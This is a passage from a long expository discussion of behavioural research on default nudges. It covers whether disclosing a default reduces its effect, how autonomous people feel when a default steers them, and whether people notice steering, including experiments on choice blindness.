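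The participants were alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, aged about fifty on average. The article gives their number as 758 in one place and 1,027 in another. They filled in an imaginary directive online, starting with a general goal, such as living as long as possible or relieving pain even if that meant dying sooner. Then they chose whether to accept resuscitation, dialysis, a feeding tube, intensive care and a ventilator, refuse each one for the sake of comfort, or leave the decision to someone else.

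The form came with answers already ticked. These defaults were randomly set to favour either comfort or prolonging life, and people were randomly assigned to read a message about them before or after filling in the form. The message explained what a default is and said that other participants had the opposite one. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked, so they could change their minds. The table gives the percentage of decisions about the five treatments that favoured comfort.

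| Situation | Comfort default | Life-prolonging default | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First form, before any disclosure | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| First form, after disclosure | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Second form, for people who learned about the default after the first | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |

The default still made a difference when people knew about it in advance. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can disclose defaults with little loss of effect, but this is generous, since the gap between the default groups was about two fifths smaller after a warning. The average effect across the five treatments was still statistically significant, but dialysis was the only treatment with a significant effect of its own. People who had read the warning also left fewer decisions to someone else, about 22% compared with more than 28%. If this difference is real, the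 warning encouraged people to decide for themselves, whichever default they had.

It is more surprising that the first default still made a difference of 11 points on the second form. By then people knew that chance had determined their default, and they had to answer every question again with nothing ticked. The first default may have led them to think of reasons for the option it favoured. They may also have been unwilling to think the matter through again, or have wanted to be consistent.

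The defaults did not affect which general goal people chose. About four in five chose comfort on the first form, whichever default they had and whether or not they had read the warning. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that these highly educated participants had firm views about this. In another study, with seriously ill patients and real directives, defaults did have a large effect on the general goal, so the online results may not apply in hospitals.

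### Ten euros and the climate

Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues used real money instead of an imaginary form in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). They gave 214 students in Rotterdam ten euros each and asked how much they wanted to contribute to a climate protection fund, which would buy carbon emission permits and take them off the market. Students in the control group typed in an amount. The others could click one button to give eight euros or another to enter a different amount on a separate screen. Some of these students also read that the preselected amount might influence them, that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, or both.

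| Group | Average contribution | Gave something | Accepted the €8 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | €1.67 | 47% | – |
| Default without a message | €3.24 | 74% | 20% |
| Default with its influence disclosed | €2.49 | 67% | 7% |
| Default with its purpose disclosed | €2.92 | 72% | 15% |
| Default with both disclosed | €2.85 | 66% | 17% |

Students gave more with the default than without it, and the difference was still statistically clear when the message included the default's purpose. When the message mentioned only the default's influence, the result was inconclusive. Bruns and colleagues had predicted that this message would weaken the default most because it draws attention to a threat to people's freedom, and students who read it did give the least on average of the four groups with a default. But they did not report feeling more threatened or angrier than the others.

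The four groups with a default did not differ reliably from each other, and Bruns and colleagues take this as support for the view that defaults can be both transparent and effective. But each group had only about forty students, and contributions varied widely. By a rough calculation from their figures, the message disclosing the default's influence might have lowered the average contribution by as much as €2 or raised it by as much as €0.50. Since the default added only about €1.57, we can't rule out that this message eliminated its effect.

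### Voluntary and compulsory disclosure

People may respond differently to a disclosure if they think it was required. Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent by choice*, tested this in two online experiments with about 360 people, who had to pick a study to take part in. The studies fell into five length categories, from under nine minutes to over fifteen. Whatever people picked, they would be paid for eleven minutes of work. The eleven-to-thirteen-minute category was already ticked, so people who kept it would probably work a little longer than they were paid for.

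One group got no explanation for the tick. The other two groups each read a message explaining why it was there. One message added that the law required the explanation, and the other that whoever set the default was giving it voluntarily. The table shows how many people kept the default.

| Experiment | No explanation | Compulsory explanation | Voluntary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61% | 57% | 94% |
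| Second | 44% | 53% | 71% |

The 94% is hard to interpret because the voluntary message in the first experiment was in large type inside a brightly coloured frame. Of the people who saw it, 89% could identify the purpose of the default, compared with 42% of those who saw the compulsory message. The second experiment is the better test because the two messages were equally prominent and people understood them about equally well. The voluntary message still did better, though the evidence for the difference is modest.

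Paunov and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, people thought someone was more sincere if they explained a default without being asked. They doubt this would work everywhere, because people generally trust academics more than companies or politicians. A website that introduces its cookie notice with "We care about your privacy" is unlikely to impress a visitor who knows the law requires the notice.

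Explaining the purpose of a default can also persuade people by itself. In *Combining Defaults and Transparency Information to Increase Policy Compliance* (2020), Paunov, Wänke and Vogel tested the default and the explanation separately. Each increased compliance, and the two together increased it most. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, points out that the explanation had a somewhat larger effect than the default, and calls such a combination a "double nudge". So if more people keep a default after an explanation, this doesn't show that they mind the default less when they know about it.

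The extra persuasion is not necessarily objectionable. Bovens thinks people can keep their full autonomy when information gives them a reason to change their behaviour. If the housing office writes that it ticked the hill house because the river floods every spring, the resident can check this and decide how much flooding matters to him. A note asking him to keep the tick as a favour to the staff would pressure him without telling him anything about the houses.

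### What happens across all the studies

Hendrik Bruns, who led the climate experiment, later worked with another team on *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025), which combined 117 effects from 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Of these effects, 55 concern behaviour. People complied slightly more with disclosed nudges than with undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). A typical person given a disclosed nudge complied more than about 55% of people given an undisclosed one, where 50% would mean no difference. The effect is small by the usual conventions, though Bruns and colleagues call it medium-sized.

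The average may be misleading if studies with certain results are less likely to be published. Bruns and colleagues tried three ways to correct for this and got contradictory answers.

| Method | Estimated effect of disclosure on behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
| PET | −0.09 | −0.27 to 0.08 |
| PEESE | −0.04 | −0.13 to 0.06 |
| Selection model | 0.40 | 0.16 to 0.63 |

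In this literature, less precise studies tended to report larger benefits of disclosure, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had stayed unpublished. PET and PEESE adjust for this pattern by estimating the result of an imaginary study so large that it has no sampling error. PET fits a line to the results using their standard errors, and PEESE fits a curve using the squares of those errors. Both estimates of disclosure's effect are slightly negative, but their confidence intervals include zero.

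The selection model uses statistical significance instead. It estimates whether significant or non-significant results are more likely to be published, then adjusts the average for those that seem to be missing. Usually the missing results are non-significant, so the correction lowers the average. Here there seemed to be too few significant results, so the correction raised it.

The conflict probably arises because the literature contains many effects near zero and a few very large ones. Paunov and co-authors found some large effects in comparisons of about 100 to 165 people. PET and PEESE treat large effects in small studies as a sign of bias, although the messages in these studies may have been more persuasive. The selection model assumes the true effects follow a bell curve. A curve wide enough to include the largest effects would also include many moderate ones, so the absence of moderate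 effects can look like a gap in the published record.

Bruns and colleagues give some weight to the selection model because it did better than other methods in an earlier comparison on widely varying results. But its estimate, more than three times the uncorrected average, is hard to believe because it's unclear why researchers would have left significant benefits of disclosure unpublished.

For environmental decisions, the difference between disclosed and undisclosed nudges was 0.01, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.07. It was 0.05 for health and 0.02 for charity and similar causes. Only the category "other" showed a clear gain, of 0.23, and it includes experiments in which the message asked people to help the researchers. The test for differences between topics fell just short of significance, but the pattern suggests that ordinary disclosure does little to strengthen or weaken a nudge.

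The gain also disappears in studies that included a group without any nudge. Such a group shows whether the nudge works at all, and disclosure can't weaken a nudge that has no effect. In one vaccination study, for example, the nudges didn't increase people's intention to get vaccinated even without disclosure, so the study couldn't test Bovens's prediction. Bruns and colleagues compared disclosed and undisclosed nudges separately with no nudge, and found no reliable difference between the two average effects. This may be partly because the comparison leaves out some studies with large gains, such as Paunov and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which had no group without a default. Comparing two averages is also less precise than comparing groups within the same experiments, so it could easily miss a small gain.

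In a few experiments, disclosure did weaken the nudge. Michaelsen reports that in one by Gråd and colleagues, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they learned about the default. In another, by Steffel and colleagues, disclosure made people choosing features for an imaginary flat less likely to keep preselected luxury features, but no less likely to keep preselected environmentally friendly ones. Disclosure also weakened a nudge towards a risky lottery. People may resist a nudge more readily when they see no good purpose in it, though this would not explain the charity result.

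Bruns and colleagues found no clear effect on perceptions either. Disclosure changed desirable perceptions, such as trust in whoever set the nudge, by 0.04 standard deviations, and undesirable ones, such as a sense of threatened freedom, by 0.05. Both confidence intervals include zero and neither extends beyond 0.13, which makes a large average effect unlikely. But people's feelings may have stayed the same because many of them did not take in the disclosure.

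The evidence is also limited. Of the 117 effects, 103 involve defaults and only two come from field experiments. Only seven of the 23 publications had preregistered hypotheses. The average gain in compliance was 0.04 in preregistered tests and 0.16 in the others, though this difference could be due to chance.

Michaelsen and Sunstein concluded that the research on defaults had falsified Bovens's conjecture. For small decisions, the evidence counts against his prediction, at least if he meant that disclosure removes most of a default's effect. The two field experiments were about food, like his cafeteria example, and disclosure made almost no difference in them. But none of the 23 publications falls under finance, so his pension example remains largely untested. A person might leave a box ticked when it commits him to two minutes of unpaid work, but read the note much more carefully if it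 concerned his pension.

### Why people keep a default they know about

Suppose the resident reads the note about the hill house and leaves the tick where it is. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why people keep defaults, and which one applies to him matters more for his autonomy than the fact that the default worked.

He may not bother to move the tick. The note informs him, but he still has to compare the houses and fill in the form, so inertia can persist despite disclosure. He was free to refuse, but his staying on the hill is then very weak evidence of what he wants. Staying with a default can also be costly. In a field study described by de Ridder and colleagues, default electricity contracts led poorer households to pay more than they would have wanted to.

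The tick may also give him a reference point. If he thinks of the hill house as already his, choosing the river house means giving up the view, and that loss may matter more to him than the pleasure of living by the water. The Rotterdam experiment shows that inertia can't be the only explanation. Only a fifth of the students with an undisclosed default accepted the eight euros, but the share who gave something rose from 47% to 74%. A student who rejected the button and typed in three euros had already made the effort to opt out. Seeing eight euros as the default may have made it seem mean to give nothing.

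Knowing where a reference point came from doesn't necessarily remove its influence, just as measuring two lines in an optical illusion doesn't make them look equal. This explanation is the most troubling for autonomy. Bovens expected people to correct themselves once they understood what was influencing them. If a resident can't do that, he knows after disclosure that someone is steering him, but the default still works because the knowledge doesn't protect him.

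He may also take the tick as advice from people who know the houses better than he does. Disclosure can strengthen this effect. In experiments that de Ridder and colleagues review, a default for university courses worked better when students learned that the administration had set it. People can follow advice and still be autonomous, like the patient who wholeheartedly follows her doctor's. But the resident needs to know who is advising him and why, since the office may prefer the hill house only because it is hard to let. Advice can't fully explain the effect of defaults either. Loewenstein and colleagues told people that others had the opposite default, so they had no reason to take the ticks as advice, and the default still had some effect.

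These explanations can also offset each other. After reading the note, one resident may think about the houses and move a tick he would otherwise have left alone, while another may trust the office and keep a tick he would have moved. The same number of people would then end up on the hill with or without the note, even though it changed some of their decisions and reasons. So the note could increase autonomy even if its average effect on where people live is near zero.

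The resident may also agree with the office, either because he likes the hill or because he shares the office's purpose. People with strong environmental attitudes are more likely to accept a default that favours green products. In another study, a default that put part of people's tax refunds into savings didn't work on those who already had plans for the money. If people keep defaults because they agree with them, disclosure gives them little reason to choose differently, and their autonomy is least threatened.

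But agreement can't explain much of a default's effect. A resident who longs to live on the hill would have chosen it without a pre-ticked box, so the default made no difference to him. De Ridder and colleagues suggest that nudges work best on people who are undecided or don't much care. These people have little preference for the default to match, so when they keep the tick, it's often unclear whether they approve of the choice or merely don't object.

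The office could learn more by asking him what he wants from a house before showing him the form. De Ridder and colleagues report that defaults may have less effect when people first state their preferences, and can have none when people list the advantages of another option. More time to decide doesn't seem to reduce the effect. A resident who has just written that he wants to fish before breakfast will probably notice that the hill house is far from the river.

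## How free people feel when they are nudged

The resident who read the note and kept the tick beside the hill house may be content, or he may feel that the office made the decision for him. Researchers can't tell which by counting ticks, so they have to ask people how free they felt and compare the answers with those of people who made the same decision without a default.

Michaelsen, Johansson and Hedesström ran three online experiments with 2,083 people in total. Each experiment presented a decision in three formats. Under *opt-out*, people got the option the experimenters favoured unless they rejected it. Under *opt-in*, they got it only if they asked for it. Under *active choice*, there was no default, and they had to say yes or no.

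### Green appliances and twenty cents

In the first two experiments, people imagined moving into a flat with ten appliances. For each appliance, they could choose a standard version or an environmentally friendly one that cost one to seven dollars more a month. In the third experiment, people got a real twenty-cent bonus, which they could keep or give to hurricane relief. Afterwards they rated how autonomous they had felt, on the scale from 1 to 9 that Michaelsen and colleagues had adapted from Cornwell and Krantz.

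| Experiment | Measure | Opt-out | Active choice | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flat (290 people) | Green appliances chosen, out of ten | 6.75 | 4.23 | 3.38 |
| | Felt autonomy | 7.88 | 7.78 | 7.55 |
| Second flat (606 people) | Green appliances chosen, out of ten | 7.46 | 4.72 | 4.14 |
| | Felt autonomy | 7.84 | 7.72 | 7.49 |
| Donation (1,187 people) | Gave the bonus away | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
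| | Felt autonomy | 7.92 | 7.92 | 7.90 |

The format changed what people chose but hardly affected how autonomous they felt. When Michaelsen and colleagues pooled the three experiments, felt autonomy was 0.035 standard deviations higher under opt-out than under active choice, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.072 to 0.143. So if the opt-out default lowers average felt autonomy at all, the drop is probably less than a tenth of a point on the nine-point scale. Michaelsen and colleagues had decided to treat a drop of less than 0.102 standard deviations as negligible. They chose that limit because it was the smallest difference they had a good chance of detecting, not for any theoretical reason.

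People saw slightly more threat to their freedom under opt-out, by 0.128 standard deviations. Most of this came from the donation experiment, where ratings averaged 2.95 out of 9 under opt-out and 2.55 under active choice. When Michaelsen and colleagues asked whether people objected to the format, the ratings were low everywhere and did not differ reliably. Apparently some people noticed they were being pushed towards the charity and didn't mind. But Michaelsen and colleagues concede that sympathy for hurricane victims may have made the answers milder. A default that gave the bonus back to the experimenters would have been a harder test.

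People's ratings were more closely related to what they chose than to the format they saw. In the donation experiment, those who gave reported more autonomy (by 0.32 standard deviations) and more satisfaction (by 0.56) than those who kept the money, whichever format they had seen. A generous act may feel more like one's own, or people who are pleased with themselves may rate everything highly. In either case, a default that steers people towards something they are proud of could raise their ratings because of what they chose and lower them because they were steered, and neither effect would be visible in the average.

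### People who missed the disclosure

In the second and third experiments, half the participants were told before choosing that the format of a choice can influence people, and in which direction this one was likely to influence them. In the flat experiment, this message made no difference to how autonomous people felt. In the donation experiment, it lowered the average slightly, from 7.99 to 7.84, mainly among people who made an active choice with no default.

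The main weakness of these experiments is that many people did not take in the message. When Michaelsen and colleagues asked what the message was about, 38% of those who had seen it in the flat experiment and 47% in the donation experiment answered incorrectly. So the comparison between people who saw the message and people who did not is partly between two groups who did not know about the influence.

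Michaelsen and colleagues also analysed the people who had read the message and answered correctly. In the flat experiment, the default worked on them about as well as on everyone else. They chose 7.31 green appliances under opt-out and 4.70 under active choice, and felt about equally autonomous (7.84 and 7.79). The donation experiment turned out differently:

| Share who gave the bonus away | Opt-out | Active choice | Opt-in |
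|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 44.4% | 35.5% | 25.9% |
| People who understood the disclosure | 42.6% | 41.9% | 35.2% |

Among people who understood the disclosure, the gap between opt-out and opt-in was 7.4 percentage points instead of 18.5, and it was no longer statistically significant. This could mean that awareness weakens a default when real money is involved, as Bovens would predict. The sample may also have been too small to detect the effect, because only 313 people were left, or about a hundred for each format. By a rough calculation, the true gap could be anywhere from about −6 to 21 points, which includes both no effect and the full effect. However, a sample of this size had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 18.5 points, so chance is a possible explanation but not an especially convincing one.

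The awareness explanation also has a problem. If people had resisted the default once they understood it, giving should have fallen under opt-out, but it barely did. The gap between opt-out and opt-in shrank mainly because more people gave under opt-in. They had just learned that others tend to keep the money when that is the default, and some may have given to correct for this. People under opt-out learned that they were being steered towards a good cause, so they may have seen no reason to resist.

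But people who read instructions carefully may also be more willing to give to charity. Nobody can pick out the equally careful people among those who saw no message, so there is no fair comparison group. An experimenter could separate these explanations by requiring everyone to answer the question about the message correctly before they choose, and by recruiting enough people to detect a smaller effect.

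This uncertainty also affects the argument about autonomy. Michaelsen and colleagues point out that people who understood the disclosure in the donation experiment still felt highly autonomous, averaging 7.95 under opt-out. But if the default no longer steered these people, their ratings can't show how it feels to be knowingly steered. The flat experiment is better evidence because the default clearly steered the people who understood the disclosure, although the rent they were spending was imaginary.

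The ratings in Michaelsen and colleagues' two flat experiments also leave out anyone who could not say how the choice had been presented. In the first experiment, 56 of 362 people failed this question. They were disproportionately from the opt-out group, which ended up with 60 people against 115 in each of the others. Clearer instructions made the groups more even in the second experiment. Excluding these people makes sense for studying how people feel about a default they have seen, but it removes from the averages anyone who never noticed how the form worked, and such people are the best example of covert steering.

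### What people expect to feel

Surveys had suggested that people would mind defaults more than this. In their 2020 article, Wachner and colleagues asked people to imagine a decision and rate how autonomous they would feel. One group saw a list of fourteen green amenities for a flat, all already ticked, and then read an explanation of the technique. Their expected autonomy averaged 3.36 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.89 for people whose list had no ticks.

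A third group saw an unticked list of amenities with an appeal to think of the environment and select as many as possible. These people also averaged 3.89, even though they felt more pressure than those who saw no appeal (38 against 23 on a scale from 0 to 100). So people seem to distinguish between someone urging them and someone filling in the answer for them. In a second study, about an electricity contract, a default again lowered expected autonomy, from 3.72 to 3.31, but telling people that most tenants chose the green contract did not lower it.

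The explanation of the default included a statement that people are mostly unaware of nudges. In a third study, Wachner and colleagues left this statement out for some participants. Expected autonomy was 3.22 with the statement, 3.48 without it, and 3.65 for people who saw no nudge. Wachner and colleagues conclude that the statement was the main cause of people's misgivings, because 3.48 was not reliably lower than 3.65. But 3.48 was not reliably higher than 3.22 either, so the study does not establish that the statement mattered. It may well have, since people who read it learn that they could be steered without knowing it.

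A year later, Wachner and colleagues tested whether such expectations come true. They asked people taking a five-minute online questionnaire whether they would do a version five minutes longer for no extra pay. For some, the longer version was already ticked. Some participants only imagined answering, while others really had to decide. The table shows the results of the last and largest experiment, which had 1,322 participants.

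| Form of the question | Expected autonomy of people who imagined it (1 to 5) | People who really decided: chose the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| No default | 3.90 | 43.4% |
| Default without an explanation | 3.78 | 49.5% |
| Default with an explanation | 3.69 | 49.3% |

Among those who imagined the decision, only the difference between the explained default and no default was statistically significant. Those who actually made the decision reported about the same autonomy with all three forms of the question. Together, these results suggest that people expect an explained default to reduce their autonomy but feel no such loss when they face one.

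The default did not reliably affect choices in this experiment, so there may have been little steering for participants to feel. Wachner and colleagues did find an effect among participants who remembered what had been special about the question: 61.6% of those with the unexplained default chose the longer version, compared with 45% of those with no default. Felt autonomy still did not differ. But even in this group, the explained default did not reliably affect choices.

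In an earlier experiment with 454 people, the default raised the share who chose the longer version from 45% to 61% without lowering felt autonomy, but none of them read an explanation of the default. This is decent evidence that an effective, unexplained default does not change felt autonomy, at least when five minutes are at stake. There is much less evidence about effective defaults that are explained to people, which are the kind people worried about when they imagined them.

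*The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder) looked at explanation more directly, in an online study with 905 people. Michaelsen and colleagues cite it as evidence that disclosing a default may not change felt autonomy. *The effect of a default nudge on experienced and expected autonomy* (Weijers, Wachner and de Koning, 2024) compared expectation and experience in a field experiment on food donation instead of through online questionnaires.

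To explain why people expect a loss of autonomy that they don't then report, Wachner and colleagues cite research on the impact bias, people's tendency to overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings. Another, simpler reason may be that the people who only imagined the question could not answer it, so they never experienced unticking a box. Wachner and colleagues recognise this problem, so they compare each group only with others in the same situation. People who imagine a default may also think about whether nudging is right in principle, whereas people who face one are more likely to think about whether they have five minutes to spare.

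### People who do report less autonomy

Two studies found lower autonomy among people who had accepted a default. In the smaller study, *Are defaults supportive of autonomy?*, Arvanitis, Kalliris and Kaminiotis (2019) told 139 psychology students in Crete that the European Union was testing subsidised health insurance for postgraduates. The students compared either three or nine insurance plans and marked the one they preferred. Half were told that the European Union had preselected a plan, which was already ticked.

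The students then rated three aspects of autonomy on a seven-point scale. For locus of causality, or how far they saw themselves as the origin of the choice, they rated statements such as "I feel the selection I made is a product of my own thoughts". Among students with three plans, the average rating was 5.06 with the default and 6.16 without it. With nine plans, the default made no difference. Arvanitis and colleagues had predicted this pattern because they thought people would welcome help with a long list but not a short one. The default did not reliably affect the other two aspects, perceived choice and volition.

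A fall of 1.1 points is much larger than any effect in the American experiments. Michaelsen and colleagues are cautious about it because each combination of default and list had only about 35 students and only one of the three measures changed. Differences in what was measured may also explain some of the apparent conflict. Locus of causality concerns where a decision came from. A student who leaves a box that was ticked for her could give a lower rating because part of the idea did come from the European Union, but she might still feel that she had a choice and was happy with it.

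Arvanitis and colleagues also found that students who rejected the default averaged 5.88 for locus of causality, about the same as students who had no default (5.84), while those who accepted it averaged 4.83. The loss therefore seems to have been concentrated among students who accepted the default. But the students chose whether to accept it, so those who did may have cared less about insurance in the first place.

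The second study concerned a more serious decision. In 2020 the Netherlands began registering adults as organ donors by default. The government wrote to everyone who had not yet recorded a decision, sent a reminder six weeks later, and after another six weeks registered anyone who had still not replied as having "no objection" to donation. Because the letters went out province by province, Wachner, Adriaanse and colleagues could survey people at different stages of the process for *Does default organ donation registration compromise autonomous choice?* (2022).

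| Group | Felt autonomy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Registered a decision before the new law | 4.20 |
| Had not registered and were still waiting for a letter | 3.62 |
| Received a letter and registered a decision | 3.95 |
| Received a letter, did not reply and became donors by default | 3.28 |

People whom the government had registered by default reported the least autonomy and satisfaction, and felt the least competent to decide. At first sight, this is the clearest evidence that a default can reduce people's sense of autonomy when the stakes are high.

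But people decided for themselves whether to answer the letter. If the letter changed nobody's feelings, but people who already felt sure of themselves replied and the others didn't, the first group would still score higher than those waiting for a letter and the second group lower, as in the table. The fairest comparison is between everyone who had received a letter and everyone who had not, since this depended on where they lived. Of the 163 who had received one, 111 replied, so the average for the whole group was about 3.74, slightly higher than the 3.62 of those still waiting. Wachner and colleagues note that if they had combined those who replied with those who didn't, they would have concluded that the nudge had no effect.

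This doesn't prove that the default was harmless. The letter may have raised the autonomy of people who took the chance to decide and lowered that of people who didn't. The scale also included statements such as "I deliberated this decision", which someone who never made a decision has good reason to reject. That person's low score would accurately reflect that the decision wasn't theirs, whether or not they were upset about it. People who hadn't replied did not report feeling more pressure than those who had.

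The sample was also unrepresentative in that about 80% of the participants said they had registered before the new law, compared with only about 50% of Dutch adults. People who avoid thinking about organ donation may have avoided the survey too, and they are the most likely to become donors by default.

### Why the ratings stay high

The average ratings make it reasonable to think that defaults do no harm to felt autonomy in small decisions, but averages could easily miss harm to the people whom a default steers. In the donation experiment, opt-out led about nine more people in every hundred to give than active choice did. The others would have done the same under either format, so they had little reason to feel steered. By a rough calculation, the average rating could be 0.17 points lower under opt-out than under active choice and still fit the data. If the nine steered people accounted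 for that whole drop, each of them would have lost nearly two points on the nine-point scale. There is no direct evidence that they did, and nobody can identify them individually.

Another possibility is that people feel free because they don't notice the influence. This is plausible for the large share of participants who failed the disclosure checks. It is less plausible for the flat experiments as a whole, because everyone who remained could say how the choice had been presented. Some of them may have noticed the default without realizing it could influence them. But participants who understood a message about the default's influence felt no less autonomous, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation.

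The decisions may have been too small for people to care about. In the donation experiment, the bonus was twenty cents, although that was 40% of the basic payment. The imagined defaults fit this explanation fairly well. Expected autonomy fell by about half a point when people pictured paying more rent every month, and by less than a quarter of a point when they pictured giving up five minutes. But these scenarios also differed in other ways, such as having fourteen ticks instead of one.

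Studies outside the laboratory give mixed support. *Reducing meat consumption through default nudging*, a field study, reports that a default cut the number of meat items to less than a third of its earlier level. The people surveyed showed no increase in reactance, even over time. Choosing a meal matters more than moving a slider in a questionnaire, but the stakes are still low because people can choose differently the next day. In the Dutch study, where the stakes were much higher, people who had done nothing reported less autonomy, although self-selection may explain this.

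Ratings near the top of the scale could also conceal a difference. An average of 7.9 out of 9 leaves plenty of room for the fall that critics of nudging predict, though little for a rise. A small fall could still go unseen among people who feel so free that they would tick 9 with or without the default. However, the same scale detected the difference between givers and keepers in the donation experiment. The averages in Wachner and colleagues' experiments, at about 3.8 out of 5, were further from the top of the scale, and they didn't fall either.

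Michaelsen and colleagues discuss another possible explanation, which they call an autonomy bias. People tend to regard their actions as their own unless they have strong evidence to the contrary. This would produce high ratings under every format, whatever its effect on people's choices. The explanation is consistent with Wegner and Wheatley's account of conscious will, in which someone who thinks about the charity, clicks the button and sees no rival cause would feel that the gift was their own idea. It also fits the street magician's results, where nine in ten of the people who took the forced card said they had chosen freely.

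A good test for this bias would include a group that has no choice. If people reported nearly as much autonomy when the experimenters took the twenty cents and gave them to charity, a high rating would mean very little. None of the three experiments by Michaelsen and colleagues had such a group. In a 2019 study by Hendrik Bruns and Grischa Perino, people found a default more threatening to their freedom than a recommendation but less threatening than a mandate. This suggests that people can tell these arrangements apart when asked about threats to freedom, but it doesn't show how much their sense of authorship would fall.

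The word "bias" may also be slightly unfair to them. Someone who keeps a default and says she could have chosen differently is right, because she could have moved the tick. But she usually can't know whether she *would* have chosen differently without the default. The scales mostly ask about control, willingness and ownership, and she can answer those questions honestly without considering what she would have done on a form with no default.

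How much this matters depends on whether people are the final judges of their own autonomy. Michaelsen and colleagues describe a view on which they are, so people who judge themselves autonomous have no problem, even if they overestimate their independence. But on that view, the resident at the three doors would also have no problem, at least until he saw the floor plan.

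## Whether people notice that they are being steered

The resident at the three doors is content until he sees the floor plan, so it matters how likely he is to see it. Noticing can mean different things in different arrangements. A person might detect:

- *Presence*: someone has tried to influence the choice. The resident sees the tick and guesses that the office put it there on purpose.
- *Direction*: the influence favours a particular option, here the hill house.
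- *Effect*: the influence changed his own decision.
- *Emptiness*: the options led to the same result, or the office had settled the result beforehand.

Anyone who sees a pre-ticked box can see which option it favours, but readers of a slanted news feed may not be able to tell what it favours. The resident would find it harder to tell whether the tick changed his choice, because he would have to know what he would have done with an unticked form. To tell whether a choice was empty, he would have to learn what was behind the doors he didn't open.

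### Seeing a default but not its effect

*The default pull* (Dhingra, Gorn and colleagues, 2012) found that preselecting an option can change how much people give. In the study, 82 students divided a total of ten dollars between themselves and a stranger over four rounds. In three of the rounds, the computer had already selected one of the possible divisions. The first round mattered most, because students tended to repeat whatever they had done in it. Students gave away an average of $1.47 when the option preselected in the first round was to keep everything, and $3.14 when it was to give everything to the stranger.

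Afterwards, 69 of the students answered questions about the screen, and 20 had not noticed that anything was selected. In one group of 32 students, 26 had noticed. The experimenters asked these 26 why an option might have been selected, and 18 suggested that someone might be trying to influence them. The experimenters asked the other 37 whether the selection had affected their choices, and only three said yes.

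Many of the 34 who said no may have been right, since a default can change the average without changing everyone's choice. If every student it affected went from keeping everything to splitting evenly, about a third of the students would have had to change their behaviour to produce the gap between the two groups. That is well above three in 37, so some students were probably wrong about themselves, though, as with the donation default, nobody can tell which ones.

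People readily accept that such influences work on others. Jachimowicz (2015) gave people plain summaries of nine studies of choice architecture and asked them to predict how they and others would behave. Participants expected to be less affected than others. Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues (2021), in *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings*, found the same tendency for biases in general in three preregistered experiments with 969 people. On average, people who think this must be mistaken, because each of them is also one of the "others".

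This belief also affects which policies people accept. Cornwell and Krantz found more support for policies, including nudges, when the justification was about people in general than when it was about "you". Bang, Shu and Weber (2018), in *The role of perceived effectiveness on the acceptability of choice architecture*, found that people's approval of a nudge depended on how well they expected it to work on others. A resident who reads the note about the tick might therefore agree that people tend to keep a ticked option, but think of his neighbours rather than himself.

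### Whether people understand defaults at all

Someone who doesn't know that defaults can influence people is unlikely to suspect that one is influencing them. In *Default neglect in attempts at social influence*, Zlatev, Daniels and colleagues (2017) tested whether people know how to use defaults to influence others. Participants had to get someone to take a particular option and could decide which option would be the default. Across 11 samples with 2,844 people, 50.8% made the target option the default, about the rate expected by chance. They did no better after practice and feedback.

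McKenzie, Leong and Sher (2020), in *Default sensitivity in attempts at social influence*, attribute this result to the tasks. In several of them, participants chose a "piece of advice" that asked another person to imagine already having one of two jobs. Each piece of advice also described the advantages and drawbacks of switching, so participants were choosing arguments as well as a default. McKenzie and colleagues repeated one of these tasks and then tried simpler ones.

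| Task | Share who chose the effective default |
|---|---|
| Original task with two jobs | 38.6% |
| Same jobs, with automatic assignment to one of them | 61.5% |
| Automatic enrolment in one of two university courses | 77.8% |
| Text message to a friend about where to have lunch | 87.7% |

Even in the simpler tasks, most mistakes were not about defaults. Of the 37 people who chose the wrong default for the courses, 30 gave reasons that fitted the opposite of the preference they had been told to adopt, and some were evidently following their own taste. Zlatev and colleagues had answered an earlier critique of this kind by arguing that its tasks measured what people believed about defaults rather than how they set them. That defence is weak here because the participants did set defaults.

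So people probably understand a default when it looks like one. When someone writes to a friend, "I'll meet you at the Italian place unless you'd rather go elsewhere," both of them know she is setting a default. The 38.6% still matters, because a party that wants to steer people unnoticed has no reason to keep the arrangement simple.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested whether people notice when they are given something other than what they chose. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen picture across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of these occasions, he used a hidden second card to secretly hand over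 the face the person had rejected.

People noticed only 46 of the 354 photograph swaps at the time, or 13%. Including everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed raised the figure to at most 26%. When people didn't notice, they took the wrong photograph and explained why they had chosen it. Some praised features that only the wrong face had. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

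People also often fail to notice when a taste or smell they chose has been switched. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) set up a tasting stall where people chose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents of the containers before a second sample. People noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, which taste very different, they noticed no more than half.

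These experiments count people as blind to a swap if they say nothing, but a person may notice and keep quiet. According to The Psychologist, Johansson thought the interviews showed that participants hadn't merely been afraid to speak up. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) checked more thoroughly in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They moved the task to a computer, swapped eight of thirty choices, and measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise. At the end they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

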